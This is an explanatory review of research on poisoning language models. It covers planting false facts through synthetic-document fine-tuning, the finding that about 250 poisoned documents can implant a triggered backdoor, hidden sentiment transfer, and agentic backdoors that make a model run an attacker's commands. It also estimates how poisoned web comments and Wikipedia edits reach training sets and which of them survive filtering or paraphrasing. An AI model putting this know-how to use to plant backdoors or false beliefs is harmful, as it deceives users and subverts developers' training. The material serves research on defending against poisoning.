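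Activation patching intervenes in the model's computation. Researchers run a question through a clean version of the model and save its internal state at one layer. They then run the same question through the poisoned model, replace its state at that layer with the saved one, and run the remaining layers. If the poisoned model now gives the true answer, the replaced state carried at least part of the difference between the two models.

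Patches worked best in the last layers of each model, which were layers 29 to 36 in the 3B model and 19 to 24 in the 0.5B model. The best patches raised the margin in favour of the true answer by an average of about 4.3 in the larger model and 2.0 in the smaller. Replacing a single layer restored the true answer in 33.3 per cent of cases, and the highest success rate Churina and colleagues report is 56.8 per cent. Replacing three neighbouring layers was not consistently better than replacing the best single layer.

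The researchers also switched off individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Only a few heads had a large effect. These were clustered in the late layers of the 3B model, but in the 0.5B model some were as early as layer 1.

These interventions show that the late layers help produce the false answer, but not that the falsehood is stored there. Patching a late layer overrides more of the poisoned model's computation than patching an early one, so it is more likely to restore the correct answer regardless of which layers the poisoning changed.

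Churina and colleagues also conclude that strongly reversed facts are harder to repair, but the correlation they report seems inconsistent with this. In the 3B model, the correlation between the original margin and the gain from patching is −0.74, which would mean that the gain was larger where the margin was more negative.

### Effects on other tasks and languages

Although the training text was in English, correct answers became rarer in both English and Russian as training went on. In English, the model increasingly gave the planted answer, while in Russian it more often produced something that was neither the correct answer nor the planted one. Poisoning a model in one language may therefore make it less accurate in another without making it repeat the false claim there.

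Churina and colleagues also asked models to justify their false answers. A 7B model that gave the atomic number of helium as 4 explained that the nucleus has four protons. Another justified 5 × 6 = 25 as adding 5 to itself six times. After longer training, the models kept the false answers but often fell into repetition, and one followed "Marseille" with rambling about a weekend trip. The justifications are only suggestive, because the prompt already contained the false answer and many chatbots will defend an answer they are given. Giving the same prompts to an unpoisoned model would show how much of this behavior the poison caused.

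On general benchmarks, the largest loss was in HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The 3B model's accuracy fell from 0.529 to between 0.367 and 0.408, depending on the false share, and the 7B model's fell from 0.579 to between 0.309 and 0.365. Churina and colleagues attribute these losses to the poison, but a 3B model they trained on clean text with the same schedule lost 0.15 to 0.17, about as much as the poisoned 3B models (0.12 to 0.16). Long training on a narrow corpus is therefore enough to explain the loss at 3B. The 7B models lost more, but they had no clean comparison.

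The same gap makes another result hard to interpret. The 7B model's accuracy on a logic test rose from 0.472 to between 0.733 and 0.814 after poisoning, while the 3B model's fell slightly from 0.860. A larger model would not normally start so far behind a smaller one, so the 7B model may have scored low at first for a reason unrelated to logic, such as the format of its answers.

Poisoning hardly changed scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The 7B model scored 0.258 before poisoning and averaged between 0.246 and 0.259 afterwards, even in conditions where over half of its answers on the targeted facts were false. A general test of truthfulness can easily miss changes in facts it doesn't cover.

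### From a preferred answer to a usable belief

A model that names Marseille as the capital of France may have learned little more than a phrase. It could still place the French parliament in Paris, and it might correct itself when a user objects. *Believe It or Not* measures what it calls belief depth by testing whether a model applies a false fact to related problems, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally in the same way as a true statement.

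The method for implanting facts is synthetic document fine-tuning, which starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact is true. A language model uses this description to plan, write and revise a large set of varied documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The target model then trains on these documents by ordinary next-token prediction. In the main experiments, the target was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been trained as a chatbot. Each fact had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

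Researchers train models on synthetic documents containing a falsehood to build models for safety research, but the result closely resembles triggerless poisoning. Unlike an attacker who can only poison the data, the researchers control the training. They put a marker at the start of each document and exclude the marker from the training loss, which makes the model less likely to bring up the falsehood in unrelated conversations. The model still states the falsehood in answer to plain questions, so the marker is not a trigger for the belief. More importantly, the synthetic corpus has no matching set of documents supporting the truth, unlike the experiments of Churina and colleagues. The results on how deeply the model holds the belief therefore concern a falsehood that almost nothing in the new text contradicts.

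The 24 false facts fall into four groups, ranging from plausible claims to claims that contradict basic science.

| Kind of false fact | Example | What the original training data contained |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | nothing about the event |
| Earlier event | a golfer rejected a move to a rival tour in 2022 | reports that contradict it |
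| Subtle technical claim | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | specialised knowledge that contradicts it |
| Egregious claim | gravity follows an inverse cube law | a great deal that contradicts it |

The researchers compared the method with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the best one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit and split each description into many single-sentence edits.

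The tests of generality give a model tasks that involve the false fact without asking about it directly. For example, a model trained on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both prompting and synthetic documents led models to use the false facts in such tasks, except for egregious claims in practical tasks such as writing code. The false belief sometimes affected answers to distantly related questions. A false law of gravity, for instance, changed a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

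AlphaEdit did poorly in all these tests, and making more edits per claim did not reliably help. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, though, because it is meant for short associations, such as a country and its capital, and these facts were long narratives.

Two features of the scoring make the success rates look higher. The judge, another language model, skipped answers that were too ambiguous to classify, whereas Churina and colleagues counted such answers and found many. For events after the training data ends, even the unmodified model often leaned towards the false version. This is because the researchers had picked surprising true events, and in the false versions those events usually did not happen.

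More varied documents implant a false belief more deeply. The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed how many distinct instructions had produced them. More variety made little difference to scores on direct questions but greatly improved scores on indirect tests. Paraphrases of one description can teach a model to repeat the claim, but to predict many different texts that rely on the claim, the model also has to learn what follows from it. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents had no strong effect.

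Models typically began to believe a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Further documents increased belief most for egregious claims. Repeating a smaller set of documents also worked for plausible claims. For one egregious claim, however, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 while keeping the length of training the same reduced belief from 80 to 50 per cent.

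The probability that the original model gave to the false answer accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation in success between facts on most measures. This fits the toy model, where a falsehood that starts at a probability of 0.30 becomes the most likely answer after two false statements instead of four.

A false fact that affects a model's related answers may also affect unrelated ones. In the LessWrong post *what happens when you train models on false facts*, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model changed its related beliefs in the expected direction, but its answers on control topics, which should have stayed the same, also changed. An 8-billion-parameter model gave more stable answers on the control topics but extended the false fact to related beliefs less reliably. A small model may therefore appear to have integrated a falsehood when its knowledge has only become less stable.

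### Whether the belief survives a challenge

Prompting and training on synthetic documents gave similar results on many indirect tasks, but the prompted models' beliefs were weaker when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, the researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This reduced belief substantially in the prompted model but only slightly in the document-trained one. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text supporting the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. The document-trained models generally held their position and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, while the prompted models often conceded.

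Egregious claims were much more fragile. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model evidently retained both the planted law and the ordinary one, and the form of the question determined which it used. False claims about some of the facts Churina and colleagues tested, such as the square root of 49, would probably also count as egregious. Their models changed their answers on such facts, but the experiments did not test whether a debate or an instruction to reconsider would reverse the change.

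Sutradhar and Roger's comparison of a tagged model with models trained on one fact each, described earlier, fits this ranking. They trained 25 separate copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one invented fact. These copies did better than the tagged model on objections, and also on indirect tasks when the fact concerned an event after the model's original training data ended. With no earlier training data about the event, the tagged model tended to cite the prompt as its source.

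*Believe It or Not* tested whether longer reasoning would help a model discover the error, using Qwen3-32B and six false facts, two from each group except events after the data ends. The tests lengthened the model's reasoning in four ways, up to 1,200 tokens, and told it to look for contradictions. None of these consistently reduced belief, and the model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one case it mentioned that 350°F was common advice for baking cakes but still settled on 450°F. Beyond 1,200 tokens it only repeated itself, so the test does not show whether a model with better training in self-criticism would do better.

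Across three families of open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the false beliefs were also at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones.

To test whether the document-trained models were only pretending that the false fact was true, the researchers instructed an unmodified model to do so. It scored well on ordinary questions, but its score dropped when they told it to scrutinise its answers. The document-trained models mostly kept their scores, so pretence seems an unlikely explanation for the more plausible facts.

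### Whether the network represents the falsehood as true

Language models seem to develop an internal distinction between true and false statements, which helps them predict text because a page that contains one false claim often contains others. Behaviour alone cannot show how a network encodes a statement, but researchers can look for this distinction with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the network's internal activations.

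*Believe It or Not* trained probes on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions and applied them to the implanted facts. For most of the non-egregious facts, the probes labelled the planted claim true and the original fact false. Prompting produced the same reversal, even though prompted models often dropped the claim under pressure, so passing this test is weak evidence of a deep belief.

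A stricter test looks for any linear difference between planted falsehoods and true statements. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The implanted true facts are an important control because without them the probe could succeed by detecting anything that came from synthetic documents.

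The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all of those about events after the data ends and three of the five about earlier events. So the falsehoods that looked most like genuine knowledge to the probe were recent or minor ones, and those that contradicted well-known or technical knowledge left a detectable trace. This trace does not prove that the model disbelieved them, because the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked.

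Sutradhar and Roger used a different method, the Jacobian lens, which is a refinement of the logit lens. They counted how often the lens decoded words such as "false" and "mistaken" from the middle layers while a model produced its answer. In a model trained on one false fact, these words appeared for other false claims but not for the planted one, which gave a result similar to that of a true statement. Training had changed how the model represented the planted claim, but the model could still represent other claims as false.

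Models trained on a single false fact lost the ability to tell real entities from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by measuring the probability that a model would call something real, using 24 real entities and 24 fictional ones, which included famous fictions like Hogwarts and names they had made up. The original model separated the two groups well, and the model trained on many tagged facts kept most of that ability.

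## How much poisoned data each kind needs

Larger models usually train on more text, so they are harder to attack if the amount of poison needed grows with the training set. Until 2025, research on poisoned pretraining generally assumed that it does, and gave the attacker a fixed share of the data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1 per cent to plant the claim about California and Texas. Under a common rule known as Chinchilla-optimal training, a model trains on about 20 tokens per weight, so a model with 13 billion weights trains on 260 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of that would take 260 million tokens, which is impractical for most attackers.

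### Two hundred and fifty documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough, whatever the size of the training set. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of text, and also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

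The backdoor was meant to make the model continue with random text when a trigger string appeared and write normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers had every model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard the tokens in a text are to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly broken.

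With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

Charts published by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, show the gibberish appearing after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the two largest models, 100 to 200 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 150 to 250 in the smallest. The largest models needed slightly fewer documents, and the runs with 100 documents may have ended just short of the threshold.

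In the runs with half and double the usual text, the amount of clean text varied fourfold while the model stayed the same size, and the gibberish still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. This helps rule out coincidence as the reason the count is constant across model sizes. Larger models learn more from each example, which might have happened to offset the extra clean text they read.

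The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with two fixed shares of the largest training set.

| Amount of poison | Tokens | Share of 260 billion tokens | Documents of 1,680 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents | 420,000 | 0.00016% | 250 |
| Share of 0.001% | 2.6 million | 0.001% | about 1,550 |
| Share of 0.1% | 260 million | 0.1% | about 155,000 |

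At the share Zhang and colleagues used, there would be about 620 times as much poisoned text as the gibberish backdoor needed. The 600-million-parameter model normally trains on 12 billion tokens, so the same 250 documents make up 0.0035 per cent of its data, about 22 times their share for the largest model.

Current models train on far more text. The seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, about 23 times the largest set in these experiments. If 250 documents were still enough to poison a model of that kind, they would make up about 0.000007 per cent of its training tokens, but nobody has tested this. It is also unclear whether the number of poisoned documents or the number of poisoned tokens matters, because all the poisoned documents had the same range of lengths.

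### Language switching and fine-tuning

Models easily learn to produce gibberish, so Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint about halfway through its original training. They trained it for 300 more steps, varying the poison share between runs from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, even though those with a lower poison share had trained on much more clean text.

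The model also needed more poisoned examples in total when the researchers put more of them into each batch. They suspect that the model has to go through a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned data, so putting many examples into one update wastes some of them. In a test where whole batches were poisoned, the attack succeeded after about four batches of 1,024 examples, whether the model had previously read 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text. The number of poisoned examples needed was again independent of the amount of clean data, but it was in the thousands.

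In fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from the poisoned examples to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. This was also true of GPT-3.5-turbo, for both harmful requests and the language switch. For the switch, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to bring the success rate above 80 per cent at all three dataset sizes.

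Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the Llama results,

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of one half, it gives about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. A hundredfold larger dataset therefore costs the attacker three more examples. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one should not be trusted far outside the tested range.

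The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers reduced it to a sixteenth in the GPT-3.5-turbo language-switch experiment, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80 per cent success rate rose from 20 to 90. The number needed is therefore "near-constant" as the amount of clean data changes, but 250 documents, or any other fixed number, can't be assumed to work for every behaviour and training method.

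### Why the experiments did not include false facts

None of these experiments implanted a false belief. Souly and colleagues wanted behaviours they could measure during pretraining. This excluded compliance with harmful requests, because a model without safety training tends to comply anyway, so the backdoor would make no visible difference. Anthropic says it chose gibberish for a similar reason, since gibberish is easy to measure and can be tested without further fine-tuning.

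The appendix on the choice of behaviours lists belief manipulation, which includes the Texas claim, among the behaviours that would meet this condition. It then gives two reasons for choosing the language switch: anyone can score it objectively, and the score hardly depends on how capable the model is. It gives no separate reason for leaving out false beliefs. The study covers only backdoors, so it would exclude a changed default belief anyway.

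A triggered false fact could have been tested in the same 72 runs, because the log-likelihood margin between a true and a false answer can be computed at any checkpoint. Graf and colleagues, for example, compare log-likelihoods in models that have had no post-training.

More complex triggered behaviour may need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) implanted a backdoor that makes a model run the attacker's command on the user's computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into computer-using assistants with clean post-training data. When 0.1 per cent of the pretraining tokens (100 million) were poisoned, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time with a trigger that can occur in ordinary use and 10.5 per cent of the time with a rare string.

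These rates count a prompt as a success if the model runs the command in at least one of 32 attempts. A rate of 92.7 per cent could therefore mean that as few as 8 per cent of attempts succeed. The largest model's rate was still above zero at a poisoned share of 0.0005 per cent. That share is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

With the ordinary trigger and the most effective form of poison, the success rate rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 92.7 per cent in the largest. All three trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so the rise shows an effect of model size, but not whether success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data.

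### A change of sentiment that depended on the share

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found a different rule for an attack without a trigger. The researchers implanted a liking for a chosen target, such as Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. To make the poisoned data, they instructed a model to favour the target and had it write short replies to ordinary requests. They then removed replies that openly referred to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest.

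To measure the effect, the researchers asked each model 50 variants of a question about its favourite thing in a given category and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean replies almost never did. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64 per cent of its answers after training on the poisoned Catholicism set, and Reagan in 80 per cent after training on the poisoned Reagan set. The researchers had randomly removed a tenth of the examples from each set. The attack also largely survived data filters, including some that were given a full description of how it worked.

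Most of these datasets contained only poisoned examples. To test how dilution affects the attack, Draganov and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean examples in sets of 5,000 and 10,000, with Catholicism as the target and Gemma-3 as the model. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean examples, which had twice as many poisoned examples but the same 40 per cent share.

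The kind of request in the poisoned examples also mattered. A model trained on 5,000 poisoned replies to open-ended requests, such as a request for a story, named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20 per cent of the time when the same number of replies were to moderately open-ended requests. This may be because open-ended requests gave the model that wrote the poisoned replies more room to express its bias.

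The dilution test is much narrower evidence than the 72 pretraining runs. It covers one target, one model and a twofold range of dataset sizes, whereas Souly and colleagues varied the clean data in fine-tuning a hundredfold. It also concerns a sentiment, liking Catholicism, rather than a claim that can be true or false.

### The share of text that matches the condition

One explanation, offered in discussion of *Phantom Transfer*, is that clean data counteracts a shift in the model's default behaviour but not the effect of a rare trigger. Clean replies to ordinary requests lack the attacker's bias, so each one moves the model back towards its normal behaviour. In the gibberish experiment, the clean text almost never contained the trigger, so no amount of it could teach the model what should normally follow the trigger.

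One can express this as a share of the text that matches the condition for the falsehood, which is either the trigger or any mention of the fact. If F matching texts are false and T are true, the condition-matched share is

s = F / (F + T).

The numbers of true texts in the following table are invented for illustration. In each case, we assume that an attacker adds 250 false documents and that every document counts equally.

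| Condition | False texts | Clean texts that match | False share of matching text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare trigger is present | 250 | 0 | 100% |
| The text mentions a famous fact | 250 | 2,250 | 10% |
| The text mentions an obscure fact | 250 | 50 | 83% |

In the toy model from the previous section, the probability of the false answer settles at this share. The model would then answer falsely when the prompt contains the trigger and when asked about the obscure fact, but it would still answer correctly about the famous one. The attacker would need more than 2,250 false documents to change that answer.

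If the clean training set grows to ten times its size and true mentions grow in proportion, the share for the trigger remains 100 per cent. For the famous fact, there are now 250 false documents and 22,500 true ones, so the share falls to 1.1 per cent. For the obscure fact, there are 250 false documents and 500 true ones, so the share falls to 33 per cent, which is no longer enough to change the preferred answer.

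Both rules follow from the assumption that false statements must outnumber true ones. If a fraction r of the clean documents states a fact correctly, a training set with N clean documents contains rN true statements, so the attacker needs more than rN false ones. This number grows in proportion to N, so it is a fixed share of the training set. For a rare trigger, r is practically zero, so the number of poisoned documents needed doesn't grow with N.

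The matched share cannot be the whole explanation. A single poisoned document would make up 100 per cent of the texts containing a rare trigger, yet 100 documents failed to make the model produce gibberish. The model evidently needs a minimum number of examples to learn the behaviour. If that minimum were also 250 for a false fact, the attacker in the first version of the example would need 250 documents for the obscure fact, even though 51 would outnumber the true ones.

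If this version of the explanation is right, a false claim about something that clean text almost never mentions should follow the count rule even without a trigger. A backdoor triggered by a common phrase should depend partly on the share of poisoned data, because clean text would also contain the phrase, followed by normal continuations. Both predictions go beyond the original results.

*Phantom Transfer* attached its poison to general requests, so nearly all of the clean data matched the condition, and the 40 per cent share was about the same for the matching data as for the whole training set. A false claim about Texas competes mainly with true statements about Texas, and most of a pretraining collection is about other subjects. An attacker might therefore need a large share of the text on one fact but only a very small share of the whole training set.

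### How well the explanation holds

The two main experiments differ in much more than the presence of a trigger. One used overt gibberish in pretraining, mostly on models that started from random weights, and the other used a subtle bias in fine-tuning on models that already had something like opinions. Any of these differences could explain the different rules. The training stage alone probably doesn't explain them, because Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most.

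The Llama experiment is consistent with the idea of matched text. The researchers always included equal numbers of poisoned examples and harmful requests without the trigger that were followed by refusals. They increased the number of harmless instructions without the trigger a hundredfold, but these gave the model no reason to refuse when the trigger was present.

*Homeopathic Learning* found that similar clean examples without the trigger even strengthened the triggered behaviour, although a minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. In its bird-name experiment, cutting the poisoned examples from 600 to 100 while keeping the total the same lowered the rate of nineteenth-century replies in Gemma-3-4b-it from 77.3 to 7.7 per cent. Clean data can therefore help a backdoor, whereas a strict reading of "constant count" would treat it as irrelevant.

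*Phantom Transfer* provides one piece of evidence for attacks without a trigger. Draganov and colleagues sometimes filled up the dataset with poisoned replies to narrow requests, such as questions of fact, instead of clean replies, and this made the attack significantly stronger. The experiment does not show whether the clean replies had been counteracting the bias, as the explanation supposes, or the replies to narrow requests carried a weak bias of their own.

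The Virtual Prompt Injection experiments described earlier also fit, because the same 1 per cent poison share shifted the model's attitude to OpenAI much more than its attitude to abortion, a subject that presumably appeared far more often in its training data. The results of Churina and colleagues fit too, since false answers became more common as the false share of the text rose. However, the total amount of text stayed the same, so the number of false texts rose too.

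Graf and colleagues come closer to separating the two. They planted a preference between rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. The poison made up 0.001 to 0.1 per cent of all pretraining tokens. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the training sets grew with model size from 2.6 billion to 52 billion tokens. At a share of 0.1 per cent, the amount of poison grew from 2.6 million to 52 million tokens.

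Before post-training, the shift was roughly the same at all model sizes, especially at the higher shares. If the absolute amount of poisoned text decided the outcome, the largest model should have shifted much more than the smallest. The result supports the share rule, but only indirectly, because model size changed along with the amount of text, and the effect may already have been close to its maximum at the higher shares. The planted preference also concerned a question with no correct answer, so the clean text contained only mixed opinions about both companies.

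In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied a different triggerless effect, the damage random poison does to a model's general ability to predict clean text. In their pretraining runs, the relative rise in perplexity was roughly C · ε^a, where ε is the poison share.

The measured exponent a was not a whole number, which was unexpected. If the training objective responds smoothly to the poison, a small poisoned share ε shifts the model's weights in proportion to ε. The loss is almost flat near the best solution for clean text, so it rises with the square of that shift. The exponent should then be 2, and halving the share should reduce the damage to a quarter. The theory attributes the non-integer exponent to rare examples that account for a large part of what the model learns.

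The exponent and the constant C also changed with model size and training length. So the poison share alone does not determine the damage, even for a diffuse effect that would be expected to depend on it. The runs contained no planted belief or backdoor, and their poison shares were larger than those in most attack studies.

The experiment by Hu and colleagues fits poorly with a simple version of the explanation. The rare string was a much weaker trigger than the one that can occur in ordinary use, even though clean text would hardly ever contradict the rare string. The two tests used different kinds of prompts, and the rare string appeared beside an unrelated task, so the difference may be due more to competition within the prompt than to the training data. Still, being absent from clean text is not enough to make a trigger effective.

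The other result is that models in *Believe It or Not* usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to learn a false fact, which is 8 to 40 times the 250 that produced gibberish. They needed this many even though the matched share in the fine-tuning data was close to 100 per cent. True statements from the models' earlier training presumably still had an effect. If so, a count of matching texts would have to include that earlier training data, perhaps with less weight because it came first.

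The explanation is therefore plausible but not established, especially for false factual claims. No published experiment seems to have independently varied the number of poisoned examples and their share of the training data for such a claim. There also seems to be no published experiment that planted the same falsehood with and without a trigger and compared how much poisoned data each version needed.

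The closest comparison is again by Draganov and colleagues, who also built a version of their attack in which a mention of Reagan triggers the liking for Catholicism. The same models therefore received the same sentiment with and without a trigger. However, the triggered version used only one mixture, of 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples, so we cannot tell whether its strength depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data.

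## What survives data filtering and later training

The poison counts in the previous section refer to documents already in the training set. Most web pages never enter it, so an attacker who relies on the public web has to poison many more pages than that. Post-training may then weaken whatever the model learned from the poisoned pages that did enter it.

### From a web page to the training set

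Graf and colleagues estimated how often a stranger's comment on a web page ends up in pretraining data. They split the path into three steps and multiplied the probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. Common Crawl supplies 97 per cent of the documents available for Dolma 3, the data collection behind Olmo 3. For the second factor, they used archived pages and posted nothing on live websites. They replaced comments in these pages with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and converted the pages to plain text with a standard tool. The inserted text was still there in 71.9 per cent of cases.

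The third factor covers the Dolma 3 filters. Rules about features such as length and repetition let through 28.8 per cent of the pages. An English-language filter accepted 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality classifier accepted 47.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving 5.5 per cent of all the pages. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2 per cent, and Graf and colleagues do not regard the difference as significant. The filters score whole pages, so a short comment has little effect on the score. Whether the comment contains a trigger probably matters little at this stage.

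The product, 0.13 per cent, is the probability that a single attempt gets a poisoned page into the training set. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3 (0.067 per cent of documents), but an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach that share. To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages chosen at random.

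Even then, 250 comments contain far less text than the 250 documents that made models produce gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. At 37.5 words each, the comments total about 9,400 words, or very roughly 12,500 tokens, while the documents total 420,000 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, 250 comments may be far too few.

Another reason the estimate is probably too high is that the first factor counts every page with comments, including those where a stranger cannot easily post. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23 per cent) had forms that accepted comments without an account. Restricting the attack to such pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03 per cent. Spam protection on the server, which is invisible in an archived page, would lower it further. The filtering figure also comes from a single public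 pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently.

Some routes into the training data, such as web advertising, seem to be completely closed. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser and still found no advertiser-written text in the page itself.

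An older estimate, from Carlini and colleagues in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2024), is that an attacker could get malicious edits into at least 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia, as preserved in the copies that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3 per cent of the original OLMo training data, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27 per cent of that data through Wikipedia alone. This was their main argument that a poison share of 0.1 per cent is realistic. The same calculation using Wikipedia's share of documents in Dolma 3 gives only about 0.004 per cent, although shares of documents and shares of text are not strictly comparable.

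### Filters and false statements

The text around a comment on a web page helps the comment get through filtering. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested documents that consist entirely of suspect text, which they collected from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to AI companies' crawlers. Three annotators checked 158 of the service's text documents and found at least one defect in 69.6 per cent, including a fabricated fact in 41.8 per cent.

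The researchers then ran 968 text documents from the service through reproductions of three public curation pipelines. The table shows the share of documents that passed, with two kinds of genuine text for comparison.

| Text | DCLM | FineWeb | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 0.1% | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 0.2% | 8.7% | 15.3% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 55.3% |

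The false text passed filtering more often than ordinary web pages in two of the three pipelines, partly because only 28.1 per cent of the ordinary pages were in English. The filters rejected the service's output mainly because most of it reads like technical documentation. They rejected genuine documentation at similar or higher rates, and no filter rejected a document because it was wrong.

DCLM's figure is low because steps other than its quality classifier removed nearly everything, true or false, not because the pipeline detected the poison. Applied on its own, the classifier accepted 42.6 per cent of the Poison Fountain text and only 11.2 per cent of genuine English web pages.

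A filter that checked facts would need a reliable judge. The researchers gave six language models the same criteria as the annotators and measured the models' agreement with the human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.57, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.92 on a closely related measure.

The same study also tested three published attacks that use triggers to make a model mislabel film reviews, suggest insecure code or comply with harmful requests. For each attack, the poisoned documents passed the filters at a rate within 6.4 percentage points of the rate for their clean originals. A filter that rejects improbable text removed slightly more of the reviews containing a rare trigger word, but the published pipelines do not include such a filter. Neither a trigger nor a false claim therefore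 makes a document much more likely to be filtered out.

The researchers trained no models on these documents, so the tests show only which ones get through. Poison Fountain has no trigger, but it is a poor example of planting a belief because it generates new text for every request instead of repeating one claim. Very little output from such tools has turned up in training data so far. The researchers found 14 Poison Fountain documents in the 2026 Common Crawl archives they searched. In two crawls' worth of FineWeb (more than 443 million documents), they found one page from a different tool that traps crawlers in endless nonsense.

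The hidden bias in *Phantom Transfer*, described in the previous section, largely survived the filtering of fine-tuning data too.

### Rewriting separates a trigger from its payload

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed every filter. They inserted the four kinds of poison used by Zhang and colleagues, then used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

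| Poison | Pages | What had to survive | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the prompt after a trigger | 310 | the repetition | 1.0% |
| Compliance with harmful requests after a trigger | 300 | trigger | 6.7% |
| The same poison | 300 | harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another, no trigger | 300 | the claim | 65.3% |

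Paraphrasing training data preserves its meaning, so it removes random characters and verbatim repetition but keeps most claims. In this respect, it is a much better defence against backdoors as they are usually demonstrated than against triggerless poisoning.

Nobody has tested how paraphrasing affects a triggered false fact, but the results for harmful requests show what could happen. Paraphrasing usually removed the trigger, a meaningless string, and kept the content. Suppose an attacker's documents pair such a string with the claim that California is larger than Texas, and that the string survives in 6.7 per cent of documents and the claim, independently, in 65.3 per cent. About 4 per cent of the rewritten documents would then contain both, while 61 per cent would contain the claim without the string.

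The model would learn mostly from the larger group, in which the falsehood appears without a trigger. Rewriting would have turned an attempted backdoor into an attempt to change the model's default belief. Any user could then see the false answer, so it would be easier to discover, but it would also reach people the attacker did not intend to target.

### Four attacks in one post-training pipeline

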